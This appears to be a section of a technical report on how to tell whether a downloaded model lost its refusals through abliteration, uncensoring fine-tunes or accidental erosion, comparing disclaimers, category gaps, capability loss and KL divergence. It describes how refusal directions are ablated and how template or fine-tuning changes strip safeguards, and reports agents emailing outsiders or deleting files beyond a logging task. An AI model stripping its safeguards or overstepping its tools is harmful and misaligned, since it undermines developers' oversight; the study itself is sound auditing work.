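Suppose a developer has trained a model not to spoil detective novels, and a user asks it who the murderer is. The model could refuse and then answer anyway: "I'd rather not spoil the ending. It was the gardener." It could answer with a disclaimer: "It was the gardener, but you'll enjoy the book less for knowing." It could evade the question without saying no: "The book is a classic, with a memorable cast and a shocking last chapter." Or it could give an answer too vague to be useful: "It was someone the victim trusted."

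The first two replies both name the murderer. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, counts such replies as fulfilling the request, and counts a reply that opens with "Sure" but offers nothing useful as a refusal. This suits a test of how much harmful help a model gives. A buyer who wants to know the cause should also record any apology or warning, since different causes may affect these differently.

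Evasive replies are easy to miss because they contain no telltale phrase. *R1dacted* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, on 10,030 questions that its sister model R1 tends to censor. V3 refused only 48 and answered another 1,296 with stock replies that were favorable to China and didn't accurately address the question. A tester who counted only refusals would have found less than 4% of the censored replies.

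A model can also answer but leave out the sensitive part. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call this soft censorship. They looked for it in 14 models' descriptions of political figures, counting an omission when a description left out an achievement or accusation that most of the models mentioned. Models typically either refused or omitted things, but rarely both. The method needs several models for comparison, and it would miss anything that most of them leave out.

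Some models, including R1, write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes evasion easier to spot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on the 99 topics it censored most often, and found more keywords about the topic in the reasoning for nearly all of them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion weights. In 96% of its refusals, the model ended its reasoning as soon as it began. But 40% of the replies with empty reasoning weren't refusals. They were either short harmless answers or long replies that matched official Chinese positions. A tester who switches reasoning off, as Young did for two Qwen models, can't see this evidence.

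Vague answers are harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability to answer well. Young cites a study in which removing one direction made a model much more willing to comply with unsafe requests (its compliance rate rose from 0.10 to 0.47) but barely better at a security task (its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50). Scoring each reply separately for compliance and harmfulness helps distinguish willingness from ability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) does this for small models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

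Missing answers need their own label too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), VibeThinker-3B produced a recorded answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one safety test, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7% and made the model look safer than it was.

The parent model's developer may also have intended partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to give safe, useful redirections instead of flat refusals. A derivative of such a model could give many partial answers even if nobody had weakened its safety training.

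### Recognising harm and refusing

Models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. If so, a model could stop refusing a request and still warn the user about it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded activations in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, first at the end of the user's request and again after the last chat-template marker before the reply. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model wrongly answered had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. After the last marker, their activations resembled those of harmless requests that the model answered. The activations therefore tracked harm at the first point and refusal at the second.

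Removing the template markers that follow the request also lowered refusal rates on harmful requests, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B and by 15 to 17 points for the other two models. However, Xie and colleagues found that Llama-3 models stayed robust when the template's markers were missing, while Llama-2 and Gemma complied more. The two teams used different requests and graders, so it is uncertain how much the markers matter for any one model.

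To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues measured a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% and 100% of the time respectively. They then changed the task so that the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmful request didn't make the model call it harmless.

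The last result is the most relevant to abliteration, which also takes away the refusal direction. How much of the harm signal survives depends on how closely the two directions align. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles. If $h$ is the harm signal and $c$ is its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, ablation leaves a signal $h'$ of length

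$$\lVert h' \rVert = \lVert h \rVert \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

In Llama-2, $c$ was about 0.1 on average, so ablation would leave 99.5% of the length. Even at 0.5 it would leave 87%.

### Why warnings may outlast refusals

A warning probably requires both an internal signal that the request is risky and a habit of adding cautions to risky answers. Chat models often have this habit because their training includes answers about risky but permitted subjects, such as doses of medicine. Ablation should leave most of the signal in place, and it doesn't train the model on new replies that could break the habit. An abliterated copy of the spoiler-averse model might therefore name the gardener and still apologise for spoiling the book.

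But a warning may also be a mild form of refusal. A request might draw a warning if it moves the activations a short way along the refusal direction, and a refusal if it moves them further. Ablating that direction would then remove both. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) suggests that abliteration can make a model's wording less cautious. In a decision task, abliterated models from two families used fewer words expressing uncertainty, even though the unedited models had refused none of the 10,800 decisions. This finding was exploratory and covered only one uploader's edits, and expressing uncertainty is different from warning that something is illegal.

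Training on plain answers should remove warnings more reliably. Each example that gives the answer and stops makes a warning less likely, even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies. The models began to answer harmful requests they hadn't seen before, but the harm signal for those requests hardly changed. If such a model stops giving warnings, it has more likely learned a new style of reply than lost the harm signal. Training on replies that include warnings would make warnings more likely.

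Some uncensored models are built directly from a pretrained model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) puts Dolphin in this group and concludes that, because these models had no safety training, they never learned to distinguish harmful from benign content in their activations. They should give few warnings unless their training examples contained them.

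Training that weakens refusals by accident probably also makes warnings less frequent, much as deliberate training does. The clinic's discharge letters contain no lectures, so a model trained on them may drop its warnings along with some of its refusals. Frequent warnings would then be evidence for abliteration over either kind of training, but their absence wouldn't show whether the training was meant to remove refusals.

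The harm signal is also less dependable than this reasoning assumes. When Zhao and colleagues used it to classify harmful requests that the unmodified models had answered, it identified 93.9% as harmful in Llama-2, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The two newer models may therefore give no warning on many borderline requests. The team presents its work as proof that separate encoding exists, and warns that the findings may not hold for larger models.

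### What can be said about disclaimers in practice

Nobody seems to have published a count of disclaimers in abliterated models, uncensoring fine-tunes or accidentally weakened models, so the expected patterns are inferences. The closest evidence is a few examples from Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft. They compared DeepSeek's R1 with R1 1776, a version that the search company Perplexity had retrained to answer politically censored questions. When asked how to steal certain cars and how to run a romance scam, both models complied and added disclaimers about education and the law. The retraining hadn't removed the disclaimers in these two examples, but they were chosen by Microsoft, which had made a rival model.

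The scam replies also show why counting disclaimers isn't enough. R1 presented its reply as a lesson in spotting scams, with warning signs after the scammer's lines. R1 1776 wrote a longer script that someone could more easily use, and put the warning signs at the end. Both replies would go into the disclaimer column of a refusal profile.

A tester should calculate disclaimers as a share of answers, because a raw count can make a model look more cautious when it is only answering more requests. In the invented profile of the clinic's model, the parent added a disclaimer to 4 of its 5 drug answers (80%), and the clinic's model added one to 6 of its 15 (40%). Even this comparison is imperfect, because the new answers are to requests that the parent refused, and nobody knows how often the parent would have added a disclaimer to those. The fairest comparison uses only requests that both models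 answered, although there may be very few of these if the parent is strict.

### What each cause predicts about category gaps

A category gap is a difference in compliance rate between kinds of harm within one model. Abliteration should leave small gaps if refusals in every category depend on much the same direction. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of such a shared direction in Qwen2, where the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other kinds of harm. The same average for harmfulness directions was only 0.6, so the model's representation of harmfulness seems to vary more by kind of harm than its representation of refusal.

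If two categories' refusal directions have a similarity of 0.89, the formula above implies that removing one would leave about 46% of the other's length. People who make these edits usually average over many kinds of harm, which should leave less, but some categories could still keep more of their refusals than others.

How much refusal an edit removes also matters. The next table shows invented compliance rates for a parent model and three derivatives. For every request, the odds of an answer are ten times the parent's in the first derivative and a thousand times the parent's in the second. The third had training that affected only its responses to fraud requests.

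| Kind of request | Parent | Odds × 10 | Odds × 1,000 | Trained on fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2% | 17% | 95% | 2% |
| Fraud | 20% | 71% | 100% | 95% |
| Legal advice | 50% | 91% | 100% | 50% |
| Largest gap, in points | 48 | 74 | 5 | 93 |

A moderate loss of refusals can therefore widen the gaps even when it affects every subject equally, while a nearly complete loss closes them. A mediocre abliteration and a mild accident could both produce the second column of rates. The order of the categories may be more informative than the size of the gaps, because equal weakening keeps the parent's order, but in the last column fraud now ranks above legal advice.

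Narrow training doesn't always produce such a clear exception. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often acts on a refusal signal shared across subjects, which could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harm sometimes makes it unsafe elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' side experiment, the change spread only when the model couldn't learn it as a narrow exception.

### Gaps in ordinary models

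Models that nobody has tampered with also refuse some kinds of request much more often than others. The 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested fulfilled, on average, only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most readily gave legal advice. Gemini-1.5-Flash was the exception and refused every request for it.

Some gaps follow from a developer's policy. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics but refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. Xie and colleagues point out that this matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024. Policies also change between releases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fulfilled 12% of all requests and its Llama-3 successor 35%, so a tester has to compare a derivative with the exact release it came from.

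More recent open models vary just as widely. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five of them complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject explained 36% of the variation in compliance, the scenario 26%, and the choice of model only 15%. A 70-point gap between subjects in a downloaded model could therefore easily come from the original model rather than from anything the uploader did.

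Stricter models have less room for gaps. Three commercial models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gave unsafe answers to 3.4% to 5.5% of the SORRY-Bench prompts. If a parent model were that strict, a large gap in its derivative would almost certainly be new.

A model can seem to refuse one subject more than another only because the requests are worded differently. When Xie and colleagues rewrote their requests with technical terms, fulfilment rose by 8 to 19 points in all eight models they tried. Requests for malicious code tend to be more technical than requests for insults, so a tester should word requests in a similar style across categories where possible.

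SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, which is enough for averages across 56 models but too few to judge the gaps between categories in a single model.

### Gaps in modified models

Few results for modified models are broken down by category, and those that exist don't fit the simple predictions very well. Young's direction edits left many malicious-code refusals in the newer Gemma, but the optimised edit left only about six refusals across all 972 requests. Even if all six were about malicious code, they would be only 3% of the 200 requests on that subject. The thorough edit therefore left almost no gap in refusal rates between malicious code and everything else, although a weaker edit of the same original model could leave a large one.

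Sokhansanj's mostly abliterated models also varied in their resistance to different kinds of harmful requests, with more resistance to requests for biased content. Resistance varied by kind of harm in the models that Qi and colleagues weakened with harmless data, too.

R1 1776 is the best-known case of deliberately removing refusals on one set of subjects. Its download page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes it as R1 with further training to remove the Chinese Communist Party's censorship. Perplexity tested it for evasive and sanitised replies on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, graded by both people and language models. It reports that the model performed about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The page doesn't mention refusals of harmful requests.

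Microsoft's tests support the claim about censored subjects. Hassan and colleagues collected about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocks. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them, and Microsoft's retrained version answered 99.3%. The team gives the second figure as 2.2 times R1's rate, so R1 must have answered about 45%. The claim about reasoning is less well supported. *MAI-DS-R1*, the download page for Microsoft's version, reports that R1 1776 got significantly worse on one Chinese-language mathematics test.

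The retraining's effect on other refusals is less clear, partly because R1 refused so little to begin with. R1 had already complied with both the car-theft and scam requests. On 320 HarmBench requests, Hassan and colleagues found that their own model produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776.

The 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 gives better evidence of a deliberate gap, because someone removed one group of refusals on purpose and left others in place. Rager and colleagues built a program that gets a model to list subjects it avoids, uses each one to find more, and then checks them with separate requests. It counts a subject as refused if the model refuses at least half of those requests. The uncompressed R1 1776 resisted political censorship, but the comparison across models still lists refusals on cybersecurity, human trafficking, harassment and fraud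 for every model, including a version of R1 1776.

The political refusals partly returned in a copy compressed to eight bits per weight. Perplexity had found no political censorship with its fixed set of questions, so its results would have misled a buyer who downloaded that copy. The buyer might also have concluded from the refusals that nobody had tried to remove them.

Microsoft deliberately created a gap by training its version both to discuss blocked subjects, using about 350,000 examples, and to refuse harmful requests, using 110,000 examples of safety and non-compliance. According to the model's download page, it now discusses the blocked subjects freely but still restricts content such as instructions for violence.

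A gap is therefore poor evidence of an accident. Developers create gaps through policy, deliberate retraining can open a single subject, and a weak abliteration can leave some subjects more guarded than others. A change in the order of the categories is a better clue because it suggests the training data concentrated on certain subjects, but it doesn't show whether the maker intended the result. Training on political questions and answers opened up R1, and a poison-control service could open up the subject of poisons just as thoroughly without meaning to.

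The table lists what to expect from each cause. "Measured" means that at least one experiment found the pattern, not that it is typical.

| Sign | Abliteration | Uncensoring fine-tune | Accidental erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, as a share of answers | Mostly remain (inferred) | Disappear if the training replies are plain (inferred) | Move towards the style of the training data (inferred) |
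| Vague or evasive replies | May remain (inferred) | Rare on the subjects trained (measured in R1 1776) | Sometimes common (measured by Wang and colleagues) |
| Gaps after a partial loss of refusals | Can be large (measured by Young) | Large if the data are narrow (measured in R1 1776) | Can be large (measured by Qi and colleagues) |
| Gaps after a nearly complete loss | Small (measured by Young) | Small (inferred) | Small (inferred) |
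| Order of categories, compared with the parent | Mostly the same (inferred) | Changes if the data are narrow (inferred) | Changes if the data are narrow (inferred) |

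## Side effects on capability and on harmless requests

A model that has lost refusals may also respond differently to ordinary requests, such as trivia questions and arithmetic. If each cause damaged the model in a different way, a buyer could use the damage to tell the causes apart. Ablation should do the least damage because it is a narrow edit, while fine-tuning of any kind also trains the model to imitate the style of its examples.

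### Editing and training the same parents

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared the causes most directly, because they applied all of them to the same parent models. They made up to four altered copies of each of eleven Llama and Qwen chat models, which had 0.5 to 405 billion weights. They ablated one copy and fine-tuned another on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They fine-tuned two more on safe replies to imitate an accident, one with 50 examples and the other with 1,000.

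The compliance test was 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, with replies graded by StrongREJECT. The knowledge test was WMDP, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science that models rarely refuse. Whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so even a model that was about to refuse gave one. To measure answer quality, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated replies to 100 trivia questions.

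The team estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its compliance by its knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between the estimates for an altered copy and its parent. Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost none of the questions about biological weapons, so its estimate was about 0. Its ablated copy complied with 98% of them and got 74% of the biology questions right, so its estimate was 0.73.

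In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of biological-weapons questions the model complied with, and the second is the quality of its answers.

| Parent | Unmodified | Ablated | 51 harmful examples | 50 harmless | 1,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 80 | 67 / 81 | 58 / 58 | 34 / 65 | 26 / 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 / 89 | 85 / 87 | 70 / 74 | 64 / 73 | 66 / 76 |
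| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 93 | 98 / 92 | 73 / 70 | 74 / 83 | 86 / 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39 / 96 | 100 / 95 | 81 / 85 | 65 / 85 | 70 / 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18 / 97 | 99 / 98 | 78 / 84 | 77 / 87 | 66 / 90 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3 / 97 | not made | 80 / 92 | 60 / 91 | 77 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 / 69 | not made | 51 / 55 | 66 / 56 | 59 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75 / 87 | 92 / 82 | 79 / 69 | 62 / 68 | 78 / 71 |
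| Qwen2.5-7B | 43 / 93 | 99 / 93 | 98 / 88 | 94 / 87 | 91 / 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 / 95 | 100 / 94 | 95 / 88 | 95 / 83 | 95 / 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 / 97 | 98 / 97 | 92 / 89 | 97 / 86 | 94 / 84 |

Answer quality separates the ablated copies from the fine-tuned ones fairly well. It changed by −5 to +1 points after ablation and fell by 5 to 23 points after fine-tuning. Ten of the 33 fine-tuned copies lost less than 10 points, although Dombrowski and colleagues, whose table reports these losses, describe the usual loss as 10 to 30.

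Answer quality doesn't separate deliberate from accidental training. It fell by an average of 13 points after training on the harmful examples, 12 after 50 harmless ones and 11 after 1,000. Compliance doesn't separate them either. Llama-3.1-8B complied more after 1,000 harmless examples than after 51 harmful ones, even though many of the harmless examples were refusals of harmful requests.

These accidents may be worse than most real ones. The team and Guo and colleagues both used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B. The team's 50 examples raised the model's compliance to 74%, but after Guo and colleagues' 100 examples, only 2.4% of its replies were unsafe. The two studies used different tests and data, and may also have used different training settings. The toolkit tunes these settings automatically because small changes can determine whether safeguards survive, and a clinic would have no reason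 to look for settings that break refusals.

Ablation never changed a score on the biology, chemistry or cyber part of WMDP by more than 2 points. Most fine-tuning also had little effect, but training on 1,000 harmless examples lowered the cyber scores of the two largest Qwen models by 8 and 9 points, while training on the harmful examples lowered them by 1 point each. Training on the 1,000 examples took about nine times as many steps, so the loss probably depends on how much training a model gets rather than on whether the examples are harmful.

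The models may have lost quality because they picked up a new style, not because they lost knowledge. In all three harmful examples printed in the paper, the assistant agrees to help and then asks the user for more details. A model that answered a trivia question this way would get a poor rating even if it knew the answer. A buyer who sees a drop in quality should read some of the answers, since their style may show what the training examples looked like.

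The result for ablation is partly due to how the team chose refusal directions. They accepted a direction only if removing it left the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. No direction passed for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so they left that model out. Llama-3.1-405B has no ablated copy because the team couldn't make a good one of a model that size. The results therefore may not apply to models that uploaders edited less carefully.

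### What KL divergence measures

The check that ruled out Qwen2.5-0.5B used KL divergence, which measures how far a modified model's next-word probabilities have moved from its parent's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the parent's probability for word $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the modified model's. The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly and has no upper limit.

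Suppose someone asks for the capital of France. The parent opens its reply with "The" 70% of the time, "Paris" 20% and "It" 10%. For a modified model, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.236 - 0.139 + 0 = 0.097$$

A second modified model starts its answer with "The" 10% of the time, "Paris" 20% and "It" 70%, and its KL divergence is about 1.17. But "It is Paris" is as good an answer as "The capital is Paris". KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, whether or not the change makes its answers worse.

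In the 2025 comparison of abliteration methods, Young computed the divergence for the first word of replies to 100 harmless prompts, and treated values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1 as a large shift. Eight models given the optimised edit had divergences from 0.043 to 1.646. The two models above 1 also kept the most refusals, 42 and 54 out of 100, so a large shift doesn't indicate that the edit removed refusals thoroughly. The correlation between divergence and remaining refusals was 0.87 across all eight models, but only about 0.3 without those two.

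Young also tested three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved and the divergence after the optimised edit. The simple edits remove a direction in a single pass, without searching for the best settings.

| Parent | Unedited | Optimised edit | Two simple edits | Divergence, optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 and 44.4 | 0.043 |
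| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 and 48.3 | 0.317 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 and 70.5 | 0.248 |

The divergence did not predict the damage well. DeepSeek had the smallest divergence but lost more than 4 points, while Mistral had the largest and lost almost nothing. One reason may be that the first word of a reply reveals little about the later steps of a calculation.

KL divergence might still help to tell an edited model from a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on clinic letters would probably change how the model begins many kinds of reply, which would raise its divergence on harmless prompts. A model that has lost nearly all its refusals but has a very low divergence would look more like a careful edit. This is a guess, because neither Young nor Dombrowski and colleagues report the divergence of fine-tuned models. The buyer would need to run the parent model under the same conditions,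 as with a refusal profile.

### Whether careless editing explains the damage

The results for Yi-1.5-9B suggest that much of the damage depends on which edit is made. One edit lowered its mathematics score by 18.8 points, far more than chance could explain, while two others made no clear difference. None of the nine edits lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, by more than 1.6 points.

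Young suggests that mathematical reasoning may share circuits with refusal. The simple edits are some evidence against this, since they also target refusal but left mathematical ability intact. But the main results include refusal counts only for the optimised edit, so the simple edits may have preserved mathematical ability because they removed fewer refusals. Each result also comes from a single run.

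Ablation seems to reduce the capability of reasoning models more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, then tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and hard puzzles. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would now solve between 42% and 57%. Individual results on the mathematics test, AIME 2025, are imprecise because it has only 30 problems, but chance alone would rarely produce ten falls out of twelve.

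Some ablated models also failed to finish their reasoning. Before ablation, GPT-OSS-20B left 2.4% of its chains of reasoning unfinished on harmful prompts that it had previously refused. Ablating a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt raised this to 39.9%, with some of the reasoning stuck in loops or turning to gibberish. Ablating a direction taken from the reasoning itself raised it to only 4.1%. The other three models never exceeded 2.7%.

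These losses could result from how reasoning models work, since a long chain of reasoning gives a small disturbance more chances to cause a mistake. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models. But how they chose their edits may also have contributed. Yamaguchi's team picked the layer for each edit by how well the edit broke refusals and whether the output stayed coherent and complete. Dombrowski's team also required predictions on harmless prompts to stay nearly unchanged, which would have ruled out some damaging edits.

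In 2026, a hobbyist tested an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B that had been downloaded about 216,000 times. Its uploader calls the edit a crude proof of concept. The copy scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original model. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answers are wrong, the score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% by one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% by another. The hobbyist didn't compare the copy with a careful edit of the same original, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the crude method.

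This is minor evidence, but it agrees with Arditi and colleagues, who found that their own edits changed knowledge little and lowered truthfulness. Careless editing therefore can't fully explain the lower truthfulness. Kumar's model also became much easier to mislead after training on compliant replies, so lower truthfulness doesn't point to abliteration in particular.

### Changes in judgement

Tests of knowledge and mathematics can miss changes in a model's inclinations, such as how optimistic or cautious it is. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* measures these inclinations with a task in which skill hardly helps. It compares two ordinary chat models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen, with an abliterated copy of each. The models had to bet whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the following week. The task covered 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks, and each model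 made every decision five times, so the four models made 21,600 decisions in total. Each original model and its abliterated copy received the same analysts' notes and prompt.

The table shows how each abliterated copy differed from its parent, with 95% intervals in parentheses. For the self-criticism, each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
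|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Length of self-criticism, in words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words, per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |

Both abliterated copies were more optimistic, in falling markets as well as rising ones. They also criticised themselves at greater length and with fewer words of doubt. Confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose substantially in Qwen. Neither copy became better at predicting prices.

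The rise in optimism is the best-supported result, because the author predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The results for length and vocabulary are exploratory. The author also predicted that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer, but the four models almost never made decisions with confidence that low, so this test failed.

A buyer can't yet use this pattern to identify abliteration. The study included no fine-tuned copies, and fine-tuning on cheerful examples could easily make a model more optimistic too. The same uploader, huihui-ai, made both abliterated copies with a method that isn't fully public, so the effects might be specific to that method.

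The study also gives two examples of how differences in model files can be mistaken for side effects of abliteration. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so the author discarded the first run and repeated it with the parent's template. In an earlier pilot, the parent and the abliterated copy had been compressed with different software. The pilot suggested that abliteration removed low-confidence answers, but with uncompressed models, Gemma gave more of them after abliteration.

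### Reporting wrongdoing

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested how models act when they discover misconduct. Each model acted as an assistant logging a company's internal documents, with tools for sending email and for exporting, changing or deleting files. Half of the 128 document sets contained evidence of wrongdoing, and each model processed every set five times.

The table compares four ordinary models with uncensored relatives. An outside report is an email to a regulator, journalist or other outsider. Overstepping includes outside reports and any use of the tools that export, change or delete files. The first two columns of figures cover only documents that show wrongdoing, and the last covers all documents.

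| Ordinary model and relative | Outside reports | Any overstepping | Logging task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, abliterated | 43.4% → 6.9% | 57.8% → 30.9% | 98.9% → 93.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B, abliterated | 7.2% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 64.1% | 97.3% → 74.8% |
| Mistral-24B, Dolphin | 27.5% → 0.3% | 84.1% → 65.3% | 89.4% → 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolphin | 17.5% → 18.4% | 61.6% → 86.3% | 83.9% → 85.0% |

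Keluskar and colleagues call all four uncensored models abliterated, and conclude that abliteration sharply reduces outside reporting in some families. But the Dolphin models among them belong to a family uncensored by fine-tuning. The Mistral-based Dolphin appears to be the model Venice.ai commissioned, which was made by combining fine-tuning with a weight edit. Fine-tuning may therefore have contributed to the largest proportional fall in reporting (99%, against 84% for Gemma).

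Of the two models with "abliterated" in their names, only Gemma clearly reported less. Qwen-Coder's reports fell from 23 to 16 out of 320 runs, which could be chance. Overstepping rose in one of the two models and fell in the other. The two methods differed consistently only on the logging task, which both abliterated models completed less often and both Dolphins slightly more often. Two models of each kind are too few to treat this as a sign of either method, but Qwen-Coder's drop of more than 22 points would matter to anyone who wanted to use the model.

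### Over-refusal and apparent gains in skill

A model can seem to gain a skill only because it has stopped refusing harmless requests. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Refusal*, which compared ordinary and abliterated models on finding and repairing security flaws in code. These tasks are legitimate, but the requests share vocabulary with attacks.

Researchers asked Gemma-4-31B and an abliterated copy to repair 59 flaws in Java programs, wording each request in three ways. With neutral wording, the ordinary model gave a usable reply for 32 of the flaws. This fell to 13 when the prompt mentioned an authorised security review and to 8 when it used professional security terms. The abliterated copy gave 40 usable replies with neutral wording and an average of 40 with the other two, so the security wording made no overall difference.

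Across all three wordings, the abliterated copy gave usable replies to 68% of requests and the ordinary model to 30%. Those totals alone don't show that the copy was better at programming. With neutral wording in two other tests, the ordinary model gave more usable replies (68 versus 61 for 71 Python flaws, and 62 versus 54 for 65 flaws in C and C++). It also produced slightly more repairs that passed every check (6 versus 5 and 7 versus 4), but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

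Refusing less doesn't explain every gain. Li and colleagues also asked models to point to the vulnerable line in a piece of code. With neutral wording, an abliterated Qwen3.6-27B ranked a correct line first 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the ordinary model, even though both gave usable replies almost every time in a similar test. The two models were compressed files from different uploaders, so part of the gap may come from compression.

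Over-refusal often falls after abliteration, as Young's edits showed, but training can also reduce it, as it did with Wang and colleagues' reworded instructions. A drop in over-refusal therefore does not identify the cause.

An unchanged over-refusal rate is more informative than a reduced one. Only one of Young's edits didn't clearly reduce over-refusal, and it also failed to reduce refusals of harmful requests. So if a model has lost most of its refusals of harmful requests but still refuses as many harmless look-alikes as its parent, ablation is an unlikely explanation. Narrow training could produce that result, for example if the training examples covered fraud and the look-alikes are mostly about violence.

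Ablated models still seem to hedge, as expected if they encode harm and refusal separately. In Young's study, phrase matching counted 72.2% of 900 replies to harmful prompts as answers, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. The results differed mainly because many replies contained safety language but answered anyway. Yamaguchi and colleagues print one answer from each of their four ablated models, and all four answers include a warning or are presented as fiction. These are only examples, and neither study compares the ablated models with fine-tuned ones.

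### Which side effects point to a cause

The most useful sign is a clear drop in the quality of open-ended answers while multiple-choice scores stay the same. This suggests that someone trained the model, since careful ablation leaves both nearly unchanged. The test needs enough questions to detect the drop, because a fall from 93% to 83% is only just distinguishable from chance with 100 questions but very clear with 400. Good answers with almost no refusals left make careful ablation more likely but don't prove it, since Qwen2.5-7B lost only 5 points of quality after training on harmful examples.

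A gain in a specific skill is also evidence of training, because ablation gives a model nothing to learn from. If the clinic's model writes better discharge letters than its parent, someone probably trained it on letters, which makes accidental erosion more plausible. The buyer should check the gain on requests that the parent also answers, to avoid the mistake that is easy to make with the Java results. Even a real gain doesn't show that the loss of refusals was accidental. The horror writer's model may also write better horror than its parent, and anyone can fine-tune an already abliterated model.

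Most other damage depends on how well someone modified the model. Lost mathematical ability, looping reasoning and a high KL divergence can all result from a poor edit, and a better edit of the same parent model may avoid them. Badly chosen training settings can do as much harm. For example, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered the MMLU score of Guo and colleagues' Llama by nearly 14 points. Such damage gives a buyer good reason to reject a model, but it is little help in working out why the model stopped refusing.

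Changes in optimism, confidence and the reporting of wrongdoing do not yet help identify a cause. Confidence moved in opposite directions in two abliterated models, and so did overstepping. Finding out whether any of these changes is specific to abliteration would require repeating the tests on ablated and fine-tuned copies of the same parent model, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for answer quality.

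## How far a refusal profile alone identifies the cause

A refusal profile usually shows whether a model has lost its refusals. It is weaker evidence of whether someone removed them on purpose, and weaker still of which method they used.

### Whether refusals are missing

Modified and ordinary models differ so much in compliance that even a small test usually separates them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports average compliance of 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The uncensored models answered 69.3% on average and the censored ones 23.1%.

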